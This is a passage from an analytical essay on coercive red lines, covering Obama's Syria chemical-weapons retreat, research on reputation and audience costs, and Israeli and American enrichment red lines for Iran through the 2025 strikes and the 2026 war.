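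Obama said in 2016 that he was proud of the decision. His defenders compare the deal with the strike he was actually considering. American planners did not intend to bomb the chemical stocks, because that could have released the agents, so an "unbelievably small" strike would have left nearly all of the 1,300 tonnes in Syria through ten more years of war and the collapse of the government. Inspectors in 2026 were worried that militants would get hold of the far smaller amount that remained.

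The later strikes support the defenders on this point. The United States fired 59 missiles after the Khan Shaykhun attack, but Syrian aircraft were soon flying from the damaged base again, and the Douma attack followed a year later. No chemical attack on that scale followed the larger strikes of 2018, which may mean that punishment eventually worked. But by then Assad had retaken most of the rebel enclaves near Damascus and had less use for gas. The United States accused him of another chlorine attack in May 2019 but did not strike.

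It is harder to establish what the threat deterred than what it compelled. No public evidence shows that Assad passed chemical weapons to terrorist groups, but he had his own reasons not to. He apparently used no sarin between Ghouta and late 2016 or early 2017, possibly because he feared another American threat or because he had given up most of his sarin. Chlorine kills far fewer people than sarin, so even a partial switch to it probably saved lives.

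The evidence suggests that taking the deal was better than striking. The more damaging lapse came in the spring of 2014, when Washington failed to respond to the first chlorine attacks in a way that showed the ban covered all chemical weapons. It had few good ways to do so. Most of the declared stock had left Syria, but a strike might have stopped the last shipments. Acting soon became harder. American aircraft began bombing the Islamic State in Syria that September and needed Assad's air defences not to fire on them, and a year later Russian forces arrived to fight on his side.

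## Whether backing down costs a state its credibility or a leader public support

The damage that critics saw in Obama's retreat over Syria would come from both foreign governments and voters. Foreign governments infer from a state's past behavior how willing it is to carry out threats, and this inference is its reputation for resolve. Voters impose an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out. A dictator with a docile press might lose reputation abroad without facing an audience cost.

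Lost credibility and lost public support are both part of A, the cost of being seen to back down in the enforcement condition. The evidence is better for lost credibility than for lost public support (audience costs), at least among states that have quarrelled before.

### The case against reputation

President Truman justified the Korean War by saying that inaction "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere". Schelling built much of his theory of deterrence on the same idea, but scholars who checked it against the historical record found little support for it. In a 1977 study of international crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found "massive evidence" that leaders believe others are judging their resolve and "little evidence" that leaders judge others that way. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, who draw this contrast in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World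 Politics*, think it may be misleading.

Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological explanation in a 1996 book on the crises before the First World War. People tend to attribute unwelcome behaviour to character and welcome behaviour to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary welcomes the retreat, attributes it to the situation, and draws no lasting conclusion about the state's character. When the state stands firm, the adversary decides that it is stubborn. On this theory, a state can gain a reputation for resolve among its enemies but can hardly lose one. Its allies dislike a retreat, so they attribute it to the state's character and attribute firmness to the situation.

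In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He looked for cases in which a long record of retreat should have ruined a state's credibility, such as the Polish crisis of 1939, before which Britain and France had repeatedly given way to Germany. Press found that German leaders mainly discussed the military balance and how little the Western powers could do for Poland. The best-known evidence against him is that Hitler told his generals that his enemies were "little worms" and that he had seen them at Munich.

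His Cold War evidence is stronger. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass, and he made similar demands in 1961. American officials took his threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear force grew, whereas they should have begun to ignore Khrushchev if empty threats destroy credibility. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy's advisers expected an attack on Cuba to bring a Soviet move against Berlin.

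### The evidence that past retreats matter

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo objected that past behaviour and interests are not competing explanations, because governments use a state's past behaviour to judge its interests. For example, a government may see a rival give up one island and infer that the rival cares little about islands. In the next crisis, its officials may say only that the rival has little at stake, and a historian reading their minutes could wrongly conclude that they ignored the past.

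They also argued that Press and Mercer had looked at the wrong moment. Once a crisis begins, leaders concentrate on new information such as troop movements, because they have already taken the past into account. Reputation should matter more when a government decides whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned from the Suez crisis and Rhodesia that Britain would bargain over colonies rather than fight. A study of the weeks after the invasion would have found no direct evidence of this reasoning.

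Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the idea on records of 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001. They counted a state as backing down if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and they assumed that the effect of a retreat fades by a tenth each year. Most of their tests controlled for military power, distance, alliances, type of government and the number of recent disputes. The table compares a state that yielded in the previous year with one that had not yielded for ten years.

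| New challenge | Likelihood after yielding |
|---|---|
| From any state, ignoring how many disputes the target had recently | More than 2.5 times as high |
| From any state, allowing for recent disputes | More than twice as high |
| From states other than the one it yielded to | About 1.6 times as high |
| Over territory, after yielding over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| Over territory, after yielding over something else | Far smaller rise, not statistically significant |

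Winning a dispute by force made later challenges less likely. A state that had not won one in ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody learns from a retreat. But they are correlations, and a state that is growing weaker may both yield more often and attract more challenges. Comparing each pair of states with itself over time partly answers this objection, and the effect survived, but that comparison does not account for every change within a pair. The multiples also apply to a rare event, since the records contain only about a dozen incidents a year worldwide.

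For red lines, the more important limitation is that the study counted a state as backing down when it yielded to an opponent's demand. A state that declares a red line and does not carry out its threat after a violation has also backed down, but it often gives up nothing itself and may impose sanctions instead, as the United States did with North Korea. The study does not show how much a state loses when it only partly punishes a violation.

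Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo repeated their case in War on the Rocks, an American site on defence policy, and added that governments which make concessions to separatists tend to face more challenges. A sceptic replying there accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The table partly supports the sceptic, since the effect weakens for states outside the original dispute and nearly vanishes when the issue changes.

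Renshon and colleagues used experiments to avoid confounding. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans, recruited online, to judge a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". They varied at random whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes with B, whether the same leader had been in charge, how much control that leader had over foreign policy, and which country was stronger. Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 35 percent if it had backed down before and 80 percent if it had stood firm. A's past behavior had about the same effect whichever country was stronger.

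In a second experiment, about a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran, the figures for Iran were 32 and 66 percent. The gap shrank from 45 points to 34, so richer information weakened the effect of past behaviour, but most of it remained. The respondents were not officials, who would have still more information. Because A's earlier disputes were with B, the first experiment provides little evidence about whether backing down to one opponent encourages another.

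The experiments also tested whether a predecessor's record affects a new leader's reputation. In the first one, when A's leader had complete control over foreign policy, past firmness raised estimates of A's resolve by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one was. So reputation belonged partly to the leader and partly to the country. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no difference in their historical data between states that had changed leaders since a retreat and states that had not. In *Reputation for Resolve*, Danielle Lupton puts more weight on the individual leader, arguing that each one builds a reputation over time.

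### Did Syria encourage Russia to take Crimea?

Unlike Obama's critics, Frank Harvey and John Mitton argued in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016) that reputation helped the United States in Syria. In their view, Assad and his Russian backers took the threat of August 2013 seriously because the United States had used force in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq, and Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons partly because of the reputation earned under earlier presidents. This would help explain why Assad conceded when Congress was about to refuse to authorize a strike. But American warships were also within range of Damascus, so Assad had reason to worry even if he considered only American power.

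Critics pointed to Russia's seizure of Crimea from Ukraine at the end of February 2014, less than six months after the chemical weapons deal. Senator John McCain blamed the seizure on Obama's "feckless" foreign policy. Russia had negotiated that deal, so its leaders had seen firsthand that Obama was reluctant to fight.

Russia had strong reasons to seize Crimea that were unrelated to Syria. Ukraine's pro-Russian president had just fled after months of protests, and Moscow feared for its naval base at Sevastopol. Ukraine was not a NATO member and Obama had not threatened to fight for it, so President Vladimir Putin had no American threat to doubt. As Obama pointed out in 2016, Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, when more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq and few people thought the United States was reluctant to use force. No published Russian record shows Putin citing Syria as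 a reason for seizing Crimea.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that Obama's retreat over Syria caused Russia to take Crimea. If the retreat counts as yielding and the average effect on outside states applied to Russia, 1 of every 1.6 challenges that follow a retreat would have happened anyway, so the chance is 0.6/1.6, or about 38 percent. Using the larger effect for all states would raise it to about half. Both figures are probably too high, because Crimea was a territorial dispute and Syria was not, and because Obama got most of Assad's chemical stock in return for calling off the strike. Syria may have made Moscow a little more confident, but it is a poor explanation of why Russia took Crimea.

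### Fearon's model of audience costs

The standard theory of the domestic penalty for backing down comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon wanted to explain how a leader can convince an opponent that a threat is serious when a bluffing leader would say the same words. He argued that a public threat is believable if voters will punish the leader for abandoning it.

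In the model, two states want the same prize, worth v to each. At every moment each leader may attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses the prize to the other side and incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. In a simple version, this cost grows by r each day and reaches r × t after t days. Each leader also has a cost of war, c, which the other leader doesn't know.

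A leader prefers war to backing down once r × t exceeds c, where t is the number of days and r is higher when voters are more demanding. If c is 4, this happens after four days when voters are demanding (r = 1) and after sixteen days when they are indifferent (r = 0.25).

A leader who does not want to fight has to decide how long to bluff. One more day of bluffing adds r to the audience cost. But the opponent may give up that day, and the leader would then win the prize and escape the audience cost altogether. If h is the daily chance that the opponent gives up, the two considerations balance when

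h = r / (v + r × t)

If the prize is worth 10, the leader with demanding voters will keep bluffing on the first day only if the opponent has at least a 10 percent chance of giving up. The leader with indifferent voters needs only a 2.5 percent chance. In equilibrium, each side gives up at a rate that leaves the other with no reason to prefer bluffing to backing down, so the opponent of the leader with demanding voters gives up four times as fast. Fearon concluded that democracies should back down less often than dictatorships because democratic leaders answer to larger audiences.

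In this model, a public threat signals to the opponent that the leader is probably serious, because a bluffer would expect to be punished for backing down. It also gives the leader a new reason to fight, which is dangerous if both leaders become committed to fighting before either learns how determined the other is. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* estimates audience costs country by country with a related model of repeated disputes. It finds that larger costs encourage a country to start disputes because it expects its opponent to give in, but that the world would be more peaceful overall if costs were larger everywhere. These estimates depend on leaders reasoning roughly as the model assumes.

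### What voters do in experiments

In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish leaders who back down from a threat. Americans read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force against the invader and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was 16 percentage points higher in the second version. Respondents who disapproved tended to complain that the president had been inconsistent, had damaged the country's credibility or was incompetent.

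A penalty of 16 points is large, but Tomz did not compare it with the support a president would lose by going to war. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out that this comparison decides whether a threat is credible. If a president would lose more support by fighting than by retreating, the president has a political reason to retreat. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. Presidents did best when the foreign state conceded, and they had considerable control over the size of the audience cost before the fighting started.

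Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found a more basic problem with Tomz's comparison, which combines two reasons people disapprove of a president who makes an empty threat. Some dislike the inconsistency of backing down, while others dislike the threat of force itself, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. In an invented example, 60 percent approve of a president who stays out, 54 percent of one who threatens and then acts, and 44 percent of one who threatens and then backs down. The total penalty for the empty threat is 16 points, of which 6 are for belligerence and 10 for inconsistency. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two penalties depends on who the leader's supporters are.

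Only the penalty for inconsistency makes a red line more credible, because a president can avoid it by carrying out the threat. The penalty for belligerence comes as soon as the president makes the threat, so it gives no reason to follow through.

Results from other experiments differ on how much people dislike inconsistency. *Backing Out or Backing In* compared presidents who broke a threat with presidents who broke a promise to stay out of a conflict. Both lost support, which suggests that people care about consistency, but those who broke a threat lost more. Chaudoin (2012) told respondents that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those who already supported or opposed trade hardly reacted, and only those with no opinion minded. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes experiments by William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis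 in which people cared more about whether the leader seemed competent than about the country's reputation. If so, a leader who can make a retreat look sensible may lose little support.

### What happened to leaders who backed down

Historical case studies have found far weaker audience costs than experiments have. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit them to acting. Voters cared more about the policy than about whether it matched earlier statements, and their concern for national honour did not depend on whether anyone had issued a threat. The foreign dictators who were threatened did not reason about Western voters as the theory requires.

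Snyder and Borghard chose cases that ought to favour the theory. They class the Suez crisis of 1956 as a case where a democracy backed down and the public did not punish its leader for it. The public did punish President Carter over the Iran hostage crisis. But where audience costs appeared, voters had usually wanted a hard line before the leader threatened anything, and a leader who disappoints such voters would lose support even without a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

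The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying about a dozen crises between great powers and finding no evidence that audience costs had mattered.

Defenders of audience costs reply that historians should not expect to find them. Kenneth Schultz argued that the leaders with the most to lose from a bluff avoid bluffing, so the largest audience costs never appear in the record. This is a good reason not to judge the theory by counting punished leaders. But as Snyder and Borghard answered, leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and the theory itself requires them to take a real risk of punishment. They also doubted the experiments, because a survey tells every respondent about the broken threat, whereas a real voter may never hear of it or may have forgotten it.

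Obama's retreat in 2013 fits their account fairly well. He had made a clear, famous threat, but polls found more Americans against a strike than for it. Voters who disliked the retreat for its inconsistency were outnumbered by those who disliked the idea of a strike.

### How leaders escape

The easiest way to avoid an audience cost is to leave the threat vague. Glenn Snyder and Diesing found no crisis in which a leader's threat created a new commitment. Threats of unspecified "grave consequences" were much more common than threats of particular military action. Reagan's letter to Zia about enrichment and Obama's remark about his calculus were also vague threats.

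Even after a clear threat, a leader can say that it did not cover what the opponent did. If the line forbids offensive missiles, for example, the leader can call the missiles defensive. A leader can also claim that a minor measure, such as a boycott, carried out the threat, or promise to act later. Snyder and Borghard add that the opponent sometimes offers a small concession that both governments can describe as a compromise.

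In survey experiments, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs also "shrink dramatically" when a president can point to new information that makes retreat prudent. In one real case, the Reagan administration dropped a threat to Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft.

A leader may be able to reduce the public penalty for backing down without citing any new information. *Is There a Trump Effect* reports an experiment from the weeks after the 2016 election in which Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted this from Trump. Any leader could make the same claim.

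### Small violations on a smooth scale

If this evidence is right, audience costs should be weakest when the other side exceeds a limit on a continuous quantity only slightly. None of the experiments above tests this inference. They describe crises, invasions or broken agreements, and they do not vary how far the other side went past a limit while holding the threat constant.

Every justification for backing down is easier to use when the excess is small. Suppose the downstream prime minister has promised to close the border if the neighbour takes more than 40 percent of the river, and the meters now read 41. The prime minister can say that the reading is within the margin of error, which works as new information. Officials similarly cited a lack of proof about Syria's use of sarin in April 2013 and North Korea's warheads in 2017. The prime minister can also say that the promise was about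 serious breaches, or that closing the border over one point would hurt the country more than the lost water. Most voters would probably find the last argument persuasive, because it is true.

Voters must also learn of a violation before they can punish a leader for backing down. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argued that audience costs depend on a free press, because the public has no other reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy has turned out. An invasion makes the news, but only a few officials and specialists may hear that a meter reading has risen from 40 to 41 percent, or uranium enrichment from five to six percent.

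In Fearon's terms, r is then close to zero, and the opponent learns almost nothing from the prime minister making the promise in public. A challenger who moves in small steps can expect the declarer's voters not to get involved for some time.

On the other hand, a number makes a broken promise easy to prove, and an opposition leader can repeat "he said 40" until voters notice. This attack is most likely to work where the public already wants a hard line, but those voters might punish the prime minister even if nobody had mentioned 40. A direct test would tell respondents about the same promise and vary the reading among, say, 41, 45 and 60 percent, with and without doubt about the meter's accuracy. It would also need a group that heard no promise, to separate anger about the water from anger about the broken promise.

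Reputation abroad differs from support at home because foreign governments follow violations closely and can add them up. How much an observer learns from inaction depends on how differently a firm government and a weak one would have behaved. Suppose an observer thinks the two equally likely. If a firm government would punish a tiny violation 30 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent, one unpunished violation lowers the chance that the government is firm only from 50 to 44 percent. If a firm government would punish a gross violation 90 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent, inaction lowers that chance to 11 percent. Ten unpunished tiny violations would lower it below 8 percent if each were independent evidence. They are not fully independent, since a government may have one good reason for ignoring all ten. Still, a government that ignores small violations because each does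 it no harm at home may lose about as much credibility abroad as if it had ignored one large one.

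## Iran: enrichment red lines backed by force, 2012–2026

Pakistan and North Korea exceeded limits on their nuclear programmes but suffered nothing worse than sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026, although nobody had shown that Iran was producing weapons-grade uranium or building a weapon. The two allies had declared several limits over the years, and much of the argument about the attacks concerns which ones Iran had crossed.

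### A weapon, or the ability to build one

In March 2012 Obama said that his policy was to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, by force if necessary. Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, before it had the capability to build one. Hymans and Gratias thought his position assumed that enough uranium for a bomb is as good as a bomb. Israel also had a military reason. Iran was moving centrifuges into Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, warned that the programme would soon enter a "zone of immunity". Israel could threaten the programme only while its bombs could reach it, so it needed an earlier limit than the United States, which had heavier bombs.

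On 27 September 2012 Netanyahu held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He divided enrichment into three stages and put the line at the end of the second, when Iran would have enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment. Analysts put that amount at about 240 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, containing about 160 kilograms of uranium.

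Netanyahu's red line makes more sense as a limit on the amount of uranium enriched to 20 percent than as a ban on enriching to that level. Iran had been enriching to nearly 20 percent since 2010, so it would have broken such a ban before he announced it. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, nevertheless describe the limit as the 20 percent level itself.

### Why 20 percent is close to 90

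Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. They give uranium with a U-235 share of x a value

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

and calculate the work as

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

where P, T and F are the masses of the product, the waste and the natural uranium fed in, and p, t and f are their U-235 shares. Since no U-235 disappears, F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T is the difference between F and P.

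Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent U-235. If the waste contains 0.3 percent, producing one kilogram of 90 percent uranium requires 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 units of enrichment work. Enriching that natural uranium to 3.67 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, yields 26.6 kilograms and takes 124 units, or 64 percent of the total.

The table applies this to one bomb. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of U-235, the amount in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The last column assumes a plant that does 10,000 units of enrichment work a year, less than Iran could do in 2025.

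| Enrichment level | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of the work done | Work left | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 units | 196 days |
| 3.67% | 739 kg | 64% | 1,920 units | 70 days |
| 20% | 126 kg | 90% | 510 units | 19 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 130 units | 5 days |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first three percentage points of enrichment take nearly two-thirds of the work, and the last thirty take about 2 percent. A point near the bottom of the scale therefore takes more than 250 times as much work as a point near the top. Most of the work is removing U-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 3.67 percent enrichment there are 26, at 20 percent there are 4, and at 60 percent there is fewer than one.

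The last column gives the breakout time, which is only a rough guide. It leaves out the days technicians need to rearrange the centrifuges, and it assumes they strip the waste down to 0.3 percent at every stage, which someone in a hurry would not do. Starting from 60 percent and discarding waste at 20 percent takes 49 kilograms instead of 42 but only half the work. Levite and Dalton add that a state working in secret would probably take longer than one that openly expelled inspectors, and that the time needed to make the material gives "at best a partial and imprecise indication" of how long others have to respond.

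The arithmetic partly supports Netanyahu's choice. A state that has a bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium has done nine-tenths of the enrichment work, even though 20 percent seems far from 90. A limit at 90 percent would take effect only after the enrichment was finished.

### Staying under the line, then passing it

Iran had already begun turning some of its 20 percent gas into uranium oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. In October 2012 Barak said that Iran had used more than a third of the material this way, delaying the moment of decision by eight to ten months. The conversion continued after Netanyahu's speech. By November 2013 Iran had produced about 410 kilograms of the gas but held fewer than 200, well below 240.

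This may have been a success for a clear line, since Iran could see the number and stopped short of it. But the conversion had started before the speech, so Netanyahu's drawing cannot have been its only cause. The limit was also incomplete, because Iran could turn the oxide back into gas, although that would take time and inspectors would probably notice. Iran also raised its number of installed centrifuges from under 12,000 in August 2012 to about 19,000 in November 2013, which shortened the breakout time without adding any 20 percent uranium.

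Iran stopped enriching to 20 percent under an interim agreement that month, and a fuller deal followed in 2015 (see "The 2015 Iran nuclear deal: numerical limits, staged breaches and the return of sanctions"). President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. In April 2021, days after an explosion at the Natanz enrichment site that Iran blamed on Israel, it started enriching to 60 percent. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was doing this.

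By early 2022 Iran held about 180 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent and more than 30 at 60 percent, so it had crossed the 2012 line. Israel did not attack for another three years. Levite and Dalton describe long and agonised debates among Israeli officials. They think governments in this position generally put off using force because officials hope for better information, fear escalation, and doubt that a strike would do more than delay the programme and harden the other side's decision to build a weapon.

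### The particles at 83.7 percent

In January 2023 inspectors discovered that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges at Fordow in a way it had not declared. They took swabs of the equipment and found particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Iran said enrichment levels had fluctuated unintentionally while technicians were starting 60 percent production or changing a feed cylinder.

The undeclared connection made some governments suspect that Iran was experimenting with higher enrichment. Iran's explanation was also plausible, because enrichment can briefly overshoot when operators change how a group of centrifuges runs. A swab can pick up a single microscopic particle, so the sample showed that some uranium had reached 83.7 percent but not how much. Inspectors did not find that Iran had collected any uranium enriched to that level. That May the IAEA reported that Iran's account was "not inconsistent"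 with its findings and that the agency had no further questions, but it did not confirm the account.

American officials had struggled to measure the yields of Soviet tests, but here the measurement was good and the difficulty was interpreting it. A rule against producing uranium enriched to 84 percent would have needed a definition of how much counted as production.

The number also showed a problem with a 90 percent limit. By the formula above, enriching uranium to 83.7 percent takes 99.5 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb averaged roughly 80 percent. Iran could in principle have built a bomb from such material without crossing a 90 percent line.

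### Ninety percent and zero

Brewer and Miller nevertheless proposed a line at 90 percent in their *Foreign Affairs* article *A Redline for Iran?*. That number is less arbitrary than any other between 5 and 100 because it is already widely known as weapons-grade and Iran had no believable civilian use for such uranium. Inspectors were also visiting the plants often enough to have a good chance of detecting its production.

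The weakness of a line at 90 percent, as JINSA complained, was that Iran could stockpile material just below it. Each additional 42 kilograms enriched to 60 percent brought another bomb to within a few days of completion without crossing the line. The line became less useful as the breakout time shrank, because inspectors would have to detect the violation, and governments decide how to respond, before Iran could move the finished material elsewhere.

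In the spring of 2025, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff first suggested that Iran might keep enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, but within weeks he was calling any enrichment a red line and ruling out even 1 percent. A ban on all enrichment is easier to check than a cap, because a single running centrifuge breaks it. But it would have required Iran to publicly give up something it had been doing since 2006, which is usually harder than not starting something new. "Zero enrichment can never be accepted by us," Foreign Minister Abbas Araqchi said in February 2026, according to Reuters' *Iran insists on right to enrichment, ready for confidence-building*. He called enrichment a matter of independence and dignity.

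### Material, weapons work and the weapon

The table sets out the limits as they stood on the eve of the first attack.

| Limit | Who wanted it | Had Iran crossed it by June 2025? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enrichment | United States, 2025 | Yes, since 2006 | Iran had to give up existing plants |
| One bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium | Israel, 2012 | Yes, since about 2022 | Left out oxide and new centrifuges |
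| 90 percent enrichment | Brewer and Miller | No known production | Allowed a large stockpile at 60 percent |
| Work on a weapon | Israel, among its reasons for attacking in 2025 | Disputed | Hard for outsiders to see |
| A finished weapon | Obama, later Trump | No | Left little time to act |

The first three are capability lines. Levite and Dalton explain why governments prefer to draw lines around uranium. A usable weapon also requires a warhead design, a missile or aircraft, trained forces and a strategy, but uranium is the part outsiders can count. The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear material and little else, so no international body routinely looks for the rest. Levite and Dalton call a country a threshold state if it could have a nuclear device within three to six months of deciding to build one. They concede that equally competent experts may disagree about whether a country has reached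 that point.

A capability line also has a legal difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its non-nuclear members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons, but it does not define those terms or forbid enrichment to 60 percent. Iran has long argued that its programme was therefore lawful. However, Iran also had a duty to declare its nuclear material, and the IAEA's board found on 12 June 2025 that it had failed to do so.

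Limiting work on the weapon itself avoids the legal difficulty, because few people would defend a right to build warheads, but violations are hard to prove. Some steps, such as casting uranium metal, have hardly any civilian use, but a small team can carry out others with computers and ordinary explosives. Officials may also exaggerate their progress. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's nuclear agency, compared a bomb to a car and said that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, which could have been a confession or a bluff meant to deter an attack.

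Even whether a country has a finished weapon can be unclear. Pakistan in the early 1990s reportedly kept its uranium cores apart from its warheads, and in 1970 leaked American intelligence described Israel as having components ready for quick assembly. The US government had stretched the meaning of "possess" for Pakistan's benefit. A president who wanted to avoid enforcing a red line at a finished Iranian weapon could do the same.

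The choice among these lines depends mainly on which step toward a bomb outsiders could still stop. Netanyahu argues that producing the uranium is the last such step. Large plants are visible, but 28 kilograms of weapons-grade metal would fit in a backpack, and no air force could be sure of finding it once Iran had hidden it. Hymans and Gratias were right that the material is not a bomb. Iran would still have needed months or longer to build one, but outsiders would have been relying on spies during that time. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a government that trusts its intelligence agencies, as American officials in 2025 had some reason to.

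### The attack of June 2025

Israel struck on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons, and could have one within months. Levite and Dalton conclude that Israel acted only after apparently judging that Iran was moving past the threshold. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan, and the fighting stopped two days later.

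In March, Trump's own intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. Trump said that she was wrong. Grossi said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Gabbard was describing whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Netanyahu was mostly describing how quickly it could build one if it did. By the capability standard Netanyahu had used since 2012, Iran had been in violation for years.

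The 2012 line identified what Israel would fight over but was a poor guide to when it would attack. One possible reason Israel attacked in 2025 and not in 2022 is the new intelligence. Another is that K, the cost of enforcement, had fallen. In the autumn of 2024 Israel had crippled Hezbollah, whose rockets were Iran's main means of retaliation, and that October it had damaged Iran's air defences. Iran's ally Assad fell in December. Trump was also more willing than his predecessors to use American bombs on Fordow.

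### What the bombs left behind

Inspectors had last visited Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that on the day the attack began Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 184.1 kilograms at 20 percent, and more than eight tonnes at lower levels. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material.

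By the measure in the table, 440.9 kilograms is enough for ten bombs, with some left over. It represents about 55,000 units of separative work, or five and a half years of work for the imaginary plant. The remaining enrichment for all ten bombs would take the plant about another seven weeks. Bombing can destroy the centrifuges needed for that last 2 percent of the work, but the other 98 percent is already stored in the uranium. Unless the bombs or the rubble made the containers impossible to recover, Iran kept most of what its enrichment programme had achieved.

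A small hidden plant could then matter a great deal. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, a single group of 170 advanced centrifuges, each doing 5 units of enrichment work a year, would produce enough for one bomb in four to eight weeks, depending on how much uranium the operators were willing to waste. This is why inspectors worry about little-known plants. On 12 June 2025 Iran told them about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. They planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first.

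The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding an account of the uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency "cannot provide any information on the current size ...".

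The attackers could reply that Iran chose to shut inspectors out and that its legal duty to admit them did not lapse. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that "acts of aggression and the continuation of threats" had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Whoever is to blame, the strikes set back enrichment but also ended the monitoring on which any numerical limit depends. Inspectors might have caught Iran enriching to 90 percent before June 2025, but afterwards nobody could say with confidence whether it was enriching at all.

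### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators began indirect talks in Oman in early February 2026. Iran said it had not enriched uranium since the bombing. Reuters reported that Iran was ready to discuss the "level and purity" of future enrichment, provided it could enrich on its own soil. Mail.ru's *Сделка под авианосцами* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iranian officials had signalled a pause of up to three years and were willing to send their highly enriched uranium to another country, possibly Russia.

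Witkoff described the talks very differently. In an interview covered by Radio Svoboda's *Уиткофф*, he said the Iranians had boasted at the first meeting of having 460 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for eleven bombs, and of having evaded controls. He said the United States had offered to cooperate on energy in return for a ten-year halt to enrichment, but Iran had refused. By the end of the second meeting, he said, he thought a deal was impossible, and the third meeting, in Geneva on 26 February, was a last chance. Israel and the United States attacked two days later.

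Both accounts come from interested parties. Witkoff was defending a war, and the diplomats who spoke to the newspaper may have wanted to prevent one. Iran may also have hinted at an offer that it never formally made. If both accounts are roughly right, the two sides had accepted a temporary halt to enrichment and were disputing whether it would last three years or ten, so the dispute was again over a continuous quantity. Washington also wanted limits on Iran's missiles, which Araqchi said had never been on the agenda.

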